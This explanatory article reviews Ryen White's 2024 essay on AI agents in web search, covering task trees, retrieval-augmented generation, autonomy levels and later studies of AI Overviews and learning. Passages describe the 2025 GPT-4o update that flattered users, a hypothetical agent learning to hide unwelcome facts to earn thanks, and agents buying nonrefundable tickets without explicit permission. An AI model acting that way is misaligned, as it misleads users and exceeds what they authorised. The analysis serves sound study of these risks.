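# Ryen W. White's "Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents" (2024)

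## What is the article, and why does it call search an unsolved problem?

*Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents* (2024) is an article about the future of web search by Ryen W. White, a computer scientist at Microsoft. It appeared in September 2024 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. White argues that search engines work well for people who need a fact or a particular page, but much less well for people with a larger task, such as planning a trip. He thinks AI agents could help with these larger tasks, provided that searchers stay in control while the software does more. The article is a perspective piece and reports no experiment. White reviews earlier research, describes a kind of system that was just reaching the big search engines, and lists problems that other researchers could work on.

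White uses the term "AI agent" for an application of modern AI that helps people with complex cognitive tasks. Agents are built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that developers can adapt to many uses. White's definition of an agent includes both chat assistants that only answer questions and programs that carry out a whole job alone. Microsoft calls this type of assistant a *copilot*. White describes copilots as assistants that converse in ordinary language, accept added tools and plugins, and keep to a particular domain, such as programming or search.

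White works in information retrieval (IR), the study of how people and systems find information. His doctoral thesis (Glasgow, 2004) dealt with implicit feedback, meaning what a system can learn about what people want from their behavior while searching, a problem the article also discusses. Around the time of publication, Microsoft listed White as General Manager and Deputy Lab Director. His Microsoft profile page now gives his title as Vice President of Applied Science, in charge of the scientists for OneDrive and SharePoint, and lists earlier posts at the voice assistant Cortana and at Microsoft Health. Microsoft also owns Bing and sells a family of copilots, so it has a large commercial interest in the kind of product White is writing about. The article is open about this interest, but it is still relevant to one of the article's figures and to changes in wording between drafts.

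The article grew out of *Tasks, Copilots, and the Future of Search* (2023), a keynote White gave in Taipei in July 2023 at SIGIR, the main annual conference on information retrieval. SIGIR Forum published an extended abstract of it that December. In September 2023, White and Chirag Shah of the University of Washington ran a two-day workshop on Microsoft's Redmond campus. According to Shah and White's *Report on the 1st Workshop on Task Focused IR* (2023), they had first planned it in 2020 as a meeting on tasks in search, but the pandemic stopped them, and by the time it took place generative AI had changed its focus. Nearly 50 people attended, two thirds of them students. The participants saw uses for the new models at almost every stage of a search, but wanted them kept out of high-stakes domains. They also asked that designers respect people's need for control over the interaction, a demand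 White makes repeatedly in the article.

### Complex search tasks and the task tree

White opens the article by writing that "search is far from being a solved problem", and the claim appears again in a box of key points in the printed version. He writes that millions of people struggle with tasks on search engines every day, both because some tasks are hard in themselves and because search systems often fail to understand a task well enough to return relevant results. In support, he cites his own earlier work, a short article from 2018 in the drafts and a book from 2016 in the printed version.

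Searchers struggle mostly with what White calls complex search tasks, which are ill-defined, have several steps, or both. These tasks take many queries, often across several sessions or devices, and searchers backtrack and branch off in new directions. Complexity also depends on the searcher, since a task is easier for someone who knows the subject or has done it before. White suggests estimating complexity in practice by how much effort earlier searchers put into similar tasks, measured, for example, by how often they reworded their queries.

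Search companies and researchers have long tried to help with these tasks. Search engines suggest queries and adjust results to a person's location, reading level or history. Researchers have worked on predicting whether someone will return to an unfinished task, so that a slower, more thorough search can run in the meantime. But most of the help in use applies to a single step of a task. White shows what is missing with a tree diagram of a task, taken from *Taking Search to Task* (2023), by Shah, White and colleagues.

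The macrotask, or high-level goal, is at the top of the tree. It divides into subtasks, and the actions at the bottom are the single steps that a searcher takes. Time runs from left to right across the tree. In White's example, the macrotask is planning a vacation in Paris. Shah and colleagues had used a trip to Austin, and their branches also fit Paris. One subtask is to find the best dates, and another is to make the bookings, which split further into flights and a hotel. The actions are typing queries, clicking on results, and moving to a second page of results.

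Software can move through this tree in three directions. Moving down is decomposition, where the system takes a task such as the Paris vacation and lists the things to arrange. Moving across is prediction. Someone who has just booked a flight will probably want a hotel next, and airline websites already act on that guess. Moving up is recognition, where the system infers from a few queries that someone is planning a holiday. Shah and colleagues consider this the hardest, because actions are sparse signals and different tasks share the same steps. For example, someone searching for Paris hotels could equally be planning a honeymoon or a trip to a trade fair.

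An ordinary search engine receives little information about a task beyond queries and clicks. The rest of the task takes place on other websites, in books or in conversation with friends. People also fit what they type to what the search box handles well, which leaves out even more. Shah and colleagues imagine a searcher who enters three words about flights from London to Los Angeles when the actual task is "I need to get to the LA office for Wednesday's big meeting". The system never receives the deadline or the purpose. It usually has no plan to consult either, because people rarely map out a task at the start and they change course as they go. Such a system can handle booking a flight, but Shah and colleagues observe that people still rely on other people to plan an entire vacation.

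White sees an advantage for agents here because people describe their goals to them in sentences, which makes parts of the macrotask and the subtasks visible to the system for the first time. The agent hasn't solved the recognition problem, since the searcher is supplying information that the system would otherwise have to infer. If a person types keywords into a chat window, or leaves out the reason for the trip, the system has to infer the larger task again. In the later versions, White adds that systems are also becoming more aware of short- and long-term context, which would help in these cases, but he gives no measurement of how much.

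White's article lists three difficulties: how to represent tasks, how to observe more of them, and how to build interfaces in which people describe a task instead of typing a short query. All three already appear in a paper that Shah and colleagues released in January 2023, a few weeks before Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing and offered it as a remedy.

### The claim that half of web searches go unanswered

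White writes that recent estimates suggest half of all web searches are not answered. In both drafts, the footnote to this sentence cites only Microsoft's announcement of the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Microsoft (2023) put the world's search queries at 10 billion a day and added "we estimate half of them go unanswered". It gave no data or method in the announcement and did not define an unanswered query. Microsoft attributed the shortfall to people using search for things it was not designed to do, and presented the new Bing, an "AI copilot for the web", as the solution.

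On the same day, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi made a softer claim in an interview for Axios' *How Bing's AI reboot could shake up the search business* (2023). He said that half of queries go unanswered "or at least without very good answers". The qualification matters because one could try to count queries with no useful result, but counting those with mediocre results depends on somebody's standard of quality. White's article omits the qualification andρresents one company's estimate as "recent estimates".

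Another problem is that Microsoft counted queries, while White is concerned with tasks. By White's definition, a complex task takes many queries, some of which turn up nothing useful, so an unanswered query may be a normal step in a successful task. Someone could also get a decent answer to every query and still not have a vacation planned. White then says that many of the unanswered searches belong to complex tasks, which is plausible, but the announcement gives no data on this.

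The figure is best treated as marketing rather than a research finding. The article's other headline number, a forecast that the market for to-do applications will triple within a few years, comes from a market-research vendor. The argument built on the task tree doesn't need either number, because it is based on what a search engine can and cannot observe.

### Three versions of the text

The article exists in three versions. White posted the first on the preprint server arXiv as *Navigating Complex Search Tasks with AI Copilots* (2023). The second, *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents* (2024), followed five months later, after the magazine had accepted it. The magazine printed the third on pages 54 to 65 of volume 67, number 9.

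| | First arXiv version | Second arXiv version | Printed article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 November 2023 | 2 April 2024 | September 2024 |
| Main term | Copilot | Agent, with some leftover uses of "copilot" | Agent |
| Software stack | Microsoft's, on its Azure cloud | General, on Azure, Google Cloud or Amazon Web Services | As in the second version |
| Main examples outside search | GitHub Copilot | GitHub Copilot, Siri, Alexa, Auto-GPT | As in the second version |
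| Research opportunities | 15 | 16 | 16 |

Much of the revision is a change of vocabulary. In the first version, White explains in a footnote that "copilot" is Microsoft's term, and he includes a diagram of Microsoft's copilot stack, the layers of software from the user interface down to the cloud. In the second, he presents the same four layers as a general AI agent stack. He also replaces a reference to Microsoft's strong commitment to responsible AI with one to the need for such a commitment, whoever builds the system. He changes "task frontier" to "search frontier", his name for the limit of what search systems can do and which tasks they can support. The revised text reads less like a company document, which suits a magazine for the whole profession. The printed article lists 45 references, compared with 80 in the second version.

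Changing the word from "copilots" to "agents" did affect the content. The 2024 version defines agents in almost the same words that the 2023 version used to define copilots, but its examples are no longer all of one kind. GitHub Copilot suggests code to a programmer, who decides what to keep. White describes Auto-GPT, which is new in the second version, as a fully autonomous program that splits a task into subtasks and executes them independently. The article still says that the design of copilots keeps humans at the center of the process. Whether this is also true of agents in general was not an issue in the first version, because all its examples were copilots.

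The sixteenth research opportunity is also new in the second version. It concerns teams of specialized agents that work with one another and with people. For example, one agent might criticize and correct what another has written. White's main example is AutoGen, a framework for such teams that research groups under White at Microsoft have worked on. AutoGen appeared briefly in the first version to illustrate how people might stay in control, and the second version includes it in a separate research direction. A short passage on "action engines", systems that carry out steps of a task, appears only in print. Nath, White and colleagues later took up the theme in *From Search Engines to Action Engines*.

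### The research agenda

All three versions have the same structure. After the parts on tasks and agents, White names four main challenges (false answers, bias, effects on learning, and human control) and then lists opportunities, in the longest part of the article. Nearly every opportunity begins with a one-sentence instruction to the field, followed by a paragraph or more of detail. White calls the list a reasonable starting point and does not rank the items, so readers have to decide which matter most and which depend on others.

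Seven of the 16 opportunities fall under model innovation. The first, task modeling, follows from the tree. Researchers should find better ways to infer a task from what people type, where they are, what time it is and which applications they have open. They also have to choose whether to store the result as a tree or in another form, and White mentions more abstract options such as semantic vectors, which are lists of numbers that place similar tasks close together. A system that could estimate a task's complexity in this way could send simple requests to ordinary search and difficult ones to an agent.

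Four opportunities concern next-generation experiences, meaning what the searcher sees and does. One is to combine result lists and chat in a single interface and explain which works better for the task at hand. White expects some form of query and result list to survive because people are so used to them.

One of the two entries in the measurement group is on evaluation, where the focus on tasks departs from the field's usual practice. Much of IR research scores a system query by query, on the relevance of what it returns. White wants metrics for the whole task that measure whether the person succeeded, how much effort it took and how satisfied they were. Agents also make tests harder to repeat, because the same request can produce a different answer each time.

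The last three opportunities come under broader implications. There White discusses economics and what the writer Nicholas Vincent has called the paradox of reuse. If agents answer from other people's web pages and fewer readers visit those pages, people have less reason to write new ones, and later models will have poorer material to learn from. White proposes attribution as a safeguard, with links that return readers, and the income they bring, to the source.

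## How would agents take over a search task, and how much would they do on their own?

### From a request to an answer

Suppose someone asks a search agent to plan four days in Paris in May for two people who like museums and have a fixed budget. In the process White describes, the request first goes to the orchestrator, the software that coordinates the other parts. The orchestrator also receives the conversation so far, so a later message such as "make it cheaper" still makes sense. It passes everything to the foundation model, which writes its own search queries, perhaps on hotel prices in May and museum opening days. The search engine runs these internal queries, and the model can write more once it has the first results. The orchestrator may add ready-made answers from the search engine, such as a weather forecast. The model then writes a reply based on the retrieved material, with links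 to the sources.

This method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents at the time of a request and gives them to the model to base its answer on. White lists three advantages: developers don't have to retrain a huge model whenever a detail such as a museum's hours changes, the model gets fresh information, and links connect the answer to its sources. The answer may still misreport those sources. White also asks whether a model would do better with results in a different order, since search engines rank them for human readers. Researchers still need to test this.

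In the first version, White describes this process as how Bing works, with GPT-4 as the model. In the later versions, he describes much the same process as typical of search engines and names Google's Gemini as another agent that uses RAG.

With an ordinary search engine, the Paris traveler does most of this work. They break the trip into smaller questions, type queries for each, look through the results, open some of the websites and combine what they find into a plan. According to White, a person using an agent doesn't need to do any of this. The agent works down the task tree from the goal to the individual queries. The traveler still has to state the goal and any limits on it, and should check the reply. Microsoft's Copilot has displayed its internal queries in the conversation, which White thinks builds trust. Seeing these queries also lets a traveler notice when the system has misunderstood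 the request.

The traveler also still has to book the hotel, because the process in the diagram ends with an answer. To make the booking, an agent needs tools, which other parts of the software provide. White's agent stack has four layers. The frontend contains the user interface and developers' plugins. Below it, the orchestration layer manages prompts, supplies retrieved material and runs tools. The third layer consists of foundation models, which developers can use as they are, specialize or replace with their own. The bottom layer is cloud infrastructure. The agent's ability to act on a travel plan therefore depends not just on how well the model writes it, but on which tools developers connect and whether the traveler has to approve their use first.

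### Which tasks are easy for whom?

In White's diagram of the search frontier, search alone supports finding, learning and investigating, and agents add creative inspiration, summaries of existing views, and the synthesis of those views into new insights. He expects the frontier to move further, toward systems that help with every task for which people might need search support, including actions in the physical world. He describes the range of tasks using Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning objectives with creation at the top.

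White also draws on the taxonomy for a table that sorts 16 types of task by their complexity for the searcher and for the agent. Complexity for the searcher means the manual effort needed to complete the task, and for the agent it means the computation and number of requests needed.

| | Low complexity for the searcher | High complexity for the searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity for the agent | Find, recognize, list, define | Create, evaluate, compare, predict |
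| High complexity for the agent | Verify, decide, teach, plan | Analyze, investigate, solve, invent |

White calls the table's entries anecdotal and gives no timings, costs or error rates for them. They describe the systems of 2023, because he made the table for the paper's first version and kept the same entries in the two later versions.

White notes that creating content is easier for machines than for people, but verifying that information is correct is harder. He doesn't explain why, but the Paris trip suggests a reason. A person might spend an evening writing an itinerary, while a model can write one in seconds because it is trained largely to continue text plausibly. To check whether a museum is open on Tuesday, a person only has to look at the museum's website. For a model, a wrong opening day can be as plausible as the right one, so it has to find a source, work out whether the source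 is current and compare it with the claim. It will wrongly confirm the day if it goes back to the outdated page that caused the mistake.

The contrast works best for single facts. An itinerary may contain 30 facts, and a traveler who checks them all loses much of the time the agent saved.

White's table puts "plan" among the tasks that are easy for the searcher and hard for the agent, yet his main example of a complex search task is planning a vacation, and he recommends agents for it. He may have had a narrower kind of planning in mind, but he doesn't define the table's terms. The table is a rough illustration, and a search company couldn't use it to decide which tasks to hand to an agent.

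### Sending each request to the right system

White wants to keep ordinary search for simple tasks. Running a foundation model for every query is expensive at the scale of a search engine, and companies have spent decades refining their ranking methods for tasks such as finding a known website. People are also used to result lists. Someone who wants the Louvre's homepage needs one link, which a search engine supplies almost instantly. White expects models to become cheaper, which would weaken the cost argument, but ordinary search would still be faster and more familiar for such requests.

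White considers letting searchers choose between the two systems, recommending one to them, or routing their requests automatically from a single search box. Automatic routing could use his measure of complexity, sending a request to the agent if earlier searchers had often reworded their queries for similar tasks. He gives no threshold and doesn't test how well the measure predicts which system will serve the searcher better.

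The measure has some weaknesses. People reword queries when a task is complex, but also when they don't know the right vocabulary or the search engine handles an easy question badly. Averaging over past searchers also hides the differences between them, even though White notes that complexity depends on expertise. For example, a Parisian and a first-time visitor to Paris could type the same query but need different help.

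A bigger problem is that search logs only cover tasks people already use search engines for. Few people would have asked an ordinary search engine to write them a complete itinerary, so the logs contain little evidence of how hard that is. The estimate is therefore least reliable for tasks beyond what search engines supported, where White expects agents to help most. He also recommends agents for people who are struggling to find something. A system can detect that struggle only after the search has started, so it would need a way to switch to an agent partway through.

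White also proposes routing requests between models inside the agent, which he calls adaptive computation. A small specialized model handles what it can and passes harder requests to a larger one. The system learns from human feedback which model to use, given the limits on speed and cost.

### Degrees of initiative

Routing mistakes usually do little harm, since a traveler who gets links instead of an itinerary can ask again. Mistakes can do more harm once the system acts for the traveler, so it matters how much White would let an agent do on its own. The article makes two loose sets of distinctions, one about what a system produces and the other about who takes the initiative. It has no numbered scale of autonomy, although some descriptions credit it with a scale of autonomy levels.

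The printed text of *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents* distinguishes three kinds of product in its short passage on action engines. White writes that answer engines and action engines are joining search engines, which were once the only kind. Asked about hotels in Paris, a search engine returns a list of pages, an answer engine writes a comparison drawn from several sources, and an action engine reserves a room or helps find another agent that can. White advises developers to start with simple actions such as reservations and to attempt harder tasks as the models improve.

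Agents usually respond only when someone sends a request, but White would like them to take more initiative. With permission, an agent could send updates on a standing task, for instance when fares to Paris fall. It could also make unrequested suggestions, such as reserving a museum slot early, and "take actions directly when agent uncertainty is low". The first version of the paper included only updates and suggestions. White added direct action in the second version, where he also changed "copilots" to "agents".

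Researchers on dialogue systems have standard terms for part of this range. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) distinguishes user-initiative dialogue, in which the system only responds, from system-initiative dialogue, in which the system asks questions and the user answers. In mixed-initiative dialogue, both take an active part. White's usual arrangement is user-initiative, which can frustrate people because the system never acts as a partner in the conversation. It becomes mixed-initiative when the system offers updates and suggestions. These terms only describe who leads a conversation, so they don't cover actions an agent takes outside it, such as buying a plane ticket.

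White cites *Where Should the Person Stop and the Information Search Interface Start?* (1990), by the information scientist Marcia Bates, for the point that a searcher's involvement varies with the task. The paper also has a more detailed scale than White's, which numbers the degrees of system involvement from 0 to 4. At level 0, the person does everything. At level 1, the system lists possible search activities, and at level 2 it carries them out on command. At level 3, it monitors the search and recommends activities, either when the person asks or whenever it detects a need. At level 4, it acts automatically and may or may not tell the person afterwards. White's reactive agent fits level 2, an agent's suggestions fit level 3, and direct action fits level 4. He doesn't say whether an agent that acts directly has to report what it did.

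Bates also distinguishes four sizes of task that a system can take on, which Kriewel, Klas and colleagues (2004) explain in *DAFFODIL*. A move is a basic step, and a tactic combines a few moves, for instance to narrow a query. A stratagem is a larger set of actions that uses the structure of a field's literature, such as following references from one paper to the next. A strategy is a plan for the whole search. Typical systems at the time supported only moves. Kriewel and colleagues' library system offered stratagems as ready-made tools and left the choice of strategy to the user. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) discusses the same four sizes and examines how well search tactics carry over to generative AI.

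The size of the task matters because an agent can act only when asked and still take over most of a search. The Paris agent does nothing until the traveler writes to it, but then it chooses the queries and combines the results, which amounts to a strategy in Bates's sense. Judged by initiative alone, this agent would rank the same as a program that runs one query on command.

### Does low uncertainty replace permission?

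In his passage on human control, White says that agents should collaborate by default and "must only take control with the permission of stakeholders". This rule is hard to reconcile with a sentence shortly afterwards, which mentions permission when it introduces initiative, then gives low uncertainty as the condition for acting directly. The sentence is consistent with the rule if agents need both permission and low uncertainty to act directly, but contradicts it if low uncertainty is enough.

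On a more charitable reading, the searcher gives permission in advance and the agent acts within it when it is confident. Even then, one general permission shouldn't cover everything in the sentence. A traveler who agrees to fare alerts, which they can ignore, hasn't agreed to let the agent buy a nonrefundable ticket. For the rule to protect them, the permission needs to specify which actions it covers, how much the agent may spend and when it expires. White doesn't discuss any of these limits or say who the stakeholders are. A companion on the same flight is presumably one of them.

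The condition also depends on how well the agent estimates its own uncertainty. An agent may be sure of a flight's price and departure time but have little idea whether the traveler would rather leave a day later, and in that case it shouldn't buy the ticket. The estimates also have to be calibrated, meaning that actions the agent rates as 95% likely to be right turn out right about 95% of the time. Even then, if a trip takes ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

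The right threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which White's sentence leaves out. Let *p* be the probability that an action is what the person wants, *L* the loss if it isn't, and *c* the cost of interrupting the person to ask, with *L* and *c* in dollars. In a simple expected-cost calculation, the agent should act without asking only if (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *c*. Suppose an interruption bothers the traveler as much as losing $2. To act without asking, the agent should be more than 80% sure about a restaurant reservation that would take $10 worth of trouble to undo, and more than 99.5% sure about a nonrefundable $400 ticket. An agent with one fixed threshold would either ask too often about restaurants or buy too many wrong tickets.

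Brajnik, Mizzaro and colleagues (2002) took a more cautious approach in *Strategic Help in User Interfaces for Information Retrieval*, citing Bates in support of user control as a basic requirement for a search interface. In their design, the system coaches the searcher, who decides what to do next. They argue that neither has enough knowledge to solve the problem alone, since the system has access to the database but only the searcher can judge whether a document is useful. The system can still try a search step in the background without asking, if this is safe, and show the searcher the results. The test is whether the action can do harm, which is often easier to establish than whether the agent is right about what someone wants. An agent following this test would be able to compare fares but not buy a ticket, however likely it seemed that the searcher wanted one.

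### Comparison with five levels of autonomy

The year after White's article, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed a numbered, five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. The last column below is an interpretation that approximately matches these levels to White's gradations.

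| Level and user's role | How the work is divided | Nearest match in White's article |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request and may suggest actions | Replying when asked; making suggestions |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any time | Collaboration by default |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and works for long periods, and asks the user for preferences and feedback | Taking initiative with permission, in part |
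| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential | Acting directly when uncertainty is low |
| 5. Observer | The user can read activity logs and switch the agent off | Auto-GPT, as White describes it |

The match at level 1 is the least exact. Feng and colleagues consider the word "copilot" apt for this level and name Microsoft Copilot as an example. White's search agent waits for a request, as a level 1 agent does, but the model then breaks the task into parts when it writes its internal queries. Feng and colleagues leave that planning to the user at level 1 and assign it to the agent at higher levels.

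White's three kinds of engine don't fit on the scale because it measures autonomy, which Feng and colleagues separate from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency grows with the tools an agent has. An action engine has more agency than an answer engine because it can make bookings, but it may have little autonomy if it asks before each one. A program that watches fares day and night but can only send alerts has a good deal of autonomy and little agency. Feng and colleagues place Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a computer much as a person would, at level 2. In White's terms it would be an action engine. The web edition of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* bases its ratings of example systems on their public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

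The two works also differ on what should determine an agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat it as a decision for developers, who can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. They propose that an outside body issue certificates that set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and surroundings. White's condition would let autonomy vary from one action to the next, depending on how uncertain the agent is. Developers could combine the two approaches by fixing a maximum level and letting the agent ask more often when it is unsure.

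Asking the user more often has drawbacks too. Feng and colleagues worry that people in the approver role will stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent proposes. They also doubt that an agent can reliably recognize which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A traveler who has clicked "yes" to 20 small bookings may not read the 21st request, so an agent could follow White's permission rule exactly and still act on a request the traveler never read.

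Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation" to find the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. The evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it falls short, the evaluator repeats the test with more and more user involvement until it passes. Passing wouldn't be enough to justify direct action on White's terms, because an agent could pass on average and still be confident when it is wrong. An evaluator would also have to record the agent's uncertainty before each action and compare it with the outcome.

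## What does White say can go wrong, and what have later studies found?

In *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents*, White describes four challenges in one paragraph each and puts most of the remedies in his research agenda. He gives no figures for how often the problems occur, but other researchers have since measured several of them, often using Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results.

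### Hallucinations

White writes that searchers "rely a lot on the answers from agents", although those answers can be wrong or nonsensical. He sees gaps in the training data as a main cause. His chief remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and he also suggests adding knowledge from sources such as Wikipedia. Because some errors will remain, he wants citations that people can check easily, ideally without leaving the conversation.

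In March and April 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested how well these summaries match their sources (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). They entered 55,393 trending queries into Google and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model then split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims, didn't address 7%, contradicted 2.7%, and gave conflicting information about the rest. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

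One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to the cited material the spacecraft would only loop around it. A gap in the training data can't fully explain this mistake, because the retrieved sources contained the right information. White also recommends more reliable sources, but these may not help much with such errors, since Xu and colleagues found almost no relation between the credibility of the cited sites and the share of claims the pages supported.

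An unsupported claim can still be true. Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models and checking their answers, tested AI Overviews for the New York Times on more than 4,000 difficult factual questions. About 91% of the overviews written by Gemini 3 contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their links. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% under Gemini 2 to 56% under Gemini 3, so the overviews became harder to verify even as they became more accurate.

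Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims, a much lower share than Xu and colleagues found. Oumi's questions were harder, and it compared claims only with the passages the links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the pages. Google objects that Oumi's question set contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. Xu and colleagues' figure is probably the better guide to everyday use, although half of their queries were about sports.

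Citations help people catch errors only if people look at them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. These people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. Many of the searches may not have been worth checking. But Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, and the students still hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) described themselves as more careful than this, reporting that they double-checked AI answers to a moderate degree.

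References can also make people trust an answer that doesn't deserve it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found in an experiment with 4,927 US adults that reference links increased trust in AI answers by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. White recommends links partly because they build trust, but he also wants people to check the links.

Another approach is to show people which parts of an answer are doubtful. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this at Microsoft Research, White's own organization, a few months before he posted the first version of his paper. In the first experiment, 90 people chose between pairs of SUVs according to the ratio of cargo space to length, using either ordinary search or a tool based on GPT-3.5, assigned at random. People with the AI tool took an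 average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for the others, and both groups were right more than 90% of the time on routine comparisons. On the last comparison, which included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, 93% of the people using ordinary search chose correctly, but only 47% of those using the AI tool did.

All 120 participants in the second experiment had an AI tool. Some saw no highlighting, some saw red highlighting on numbers the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and others also saw green highlighting on the more probable numbers. On the comparison where the tool tended to err, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red only and 58% with both colors. The models were much weaker than today's, and the researchers designed the task so that the tool's errors would have low probabilities. Highlighting would help less with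 errors to which the model gives a high probability.

Li and Aral found that highlighting made people less willing to trust and share AI answers, even where it signaled high confidence. A search company that wants people to trust its answers therefore has a reason to prefer links, which increase trust even when they are broken.

### Bias and feedback

White describes several ways bias can enter an agent's answers. Models pick up stereotypes from their training data, and combining several sources can amplify the biases in them. Agents may learn from AI-generated text, including their own, which passes one model's biases on to the next. They may also favor answers that fit what searchers already believe, or that keep them engaged "regardless of the consequences for the searcher". White calls for research on biases in models, prompts and retrieved data, along with user testing and red teaming,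 in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

Outsiders can rarely see what companies train their models on, but they can examine what AI search engines cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Detection software classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that AI Overviews cite AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after controlling for the documents' rank in the search results.

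These findings suggest a faster feedback loop than the one White describes, because a model can use another model's text when it answers, without new training. Neither finding shows whether this makes answers more biased, since an AI-written page can be accurate and balanced.

White's research agenda may make the problem of agreeable answers worse. It includes "alignment", which AI safety researchers generally use to mean making a system pursue the goals people intend. White uses it to mean continually adjusting an agent through feedback. He wants agents to learn from likes and dislikes, and from signs of approval in the conversation, such as thanks. Without this, he writes, an agent's performance "will remain fixed over time".

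But people also reward answers for being pleasant. A traveler who loves a hotel is more likely to thank an agent for praising it than for mentioning the construction site next door. An agent trained on such thanks could learn to leave out the construction site. White warns about agreeable answers and recommends this kind of feedback in different parts of the article, but he doesn't discuss the connection.

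People also can't mark a tool down for errors they haven't noticed. In the first SUV experiment, participants rated the AI tool about as reliable as ordinary search, although it had just misled about half of its users. They rated their experience with it much higher, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.1 for ordinary search. A developer who relied on these ratings would have seen little reason to fix the tool.

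OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. That May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. A small test before the release had suggested that users liked the new model.

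OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. ChatGPT is also used for far more than search. Still, the company's explanation connects the kind of feedback White recommends with the kind of bias he warns about. White also proposes measuring whether people succeed at their tasks, as well as how satisfied they are. This would provide a partial check, because the traveler's opinion of the hotel after the trip is better evidence of how well the agent did than their thanks beforehand.

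### Human learning

People learn about a subject as they search for sources and read them. White worries that agents will remove some of this learning along with the time and effort. He is cautious about the size of the effect and writes of "fewer new—or simply different—learning opportunities", which researchers still need to understand. He proposes agents that recognize when someone is trying to learn and respond with detailed explanations, instructional videos and sources to work through.

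The largest test so far, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), supports White's concern. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, Melumad and Yun found that people who learned about a topic from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who used web search, even when the core facts were the same. Their explanation, which is close to White's, is that a summary spares people the work of finding and combining sources.

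Some of this evidence is participants' reports about their own learning, but the researchers also used outside judges. According to the library news site infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 people rated advice that others had written after using one of the two methods. The judges, who didn't know which method each writer had used, rated the advice based on AI answers as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

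Other results are less clear. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared people who used ChatGPT to study a nutrition topic with people who used Google. The ChatGPT group scored lower on the final test, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The group did significantly worse on a question that involved applying what they had learned to a nutrition label. In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), a study of academic search, people with an AI steering tool covered more concepts in their written summaries, while people who took notes made more connections between concepts. That result is closer to White's description of "different" learning opportunities than to a simple loss of learning.

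How well people do with an AI's help is a poor measure of what they have learned. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of experiments, describes a trial with 452 programming students in Munich. Students with AI help did better on a 90-minute exercise, but a later test without help showed that they had learned no more than the others. In a talk on Microsoft's page for *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Jake Hofman describes another experiment, in which people practicing math problems learned more from AI explanations than from seeing the answers alone, especially if they had first tried the problem themselves. Neither experiment involved search, but both suggest that a search agent should sometimes let people attempt a task before it helps.

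Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, built a search copilot in the spirit of White's proposal. It coached people in evaluating sources and refused to answer their question. They randomly assigned 261 people to one of three search pages and asked each a yes-or-no question about a medical treatment, such as whether traction helps with low back pain. The first page had only links. The second added an AI overview that they had set up to give the wrong answer. The third also added the copilot.

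| Search page | Correct answers | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Links and misleading overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Links, misleading overview and copilot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

People who saw the misleading overview gave significantly fewer correct answers than those who saw only links. Copilot users did not do significantly better than users of either other page. The researchers say copilot users matched the links-only group, but that is generous, since they scored almost 14 points lower. This difference missed the study's strict threshold for significance, but the copilot may still have put its users at a real disadvantage.

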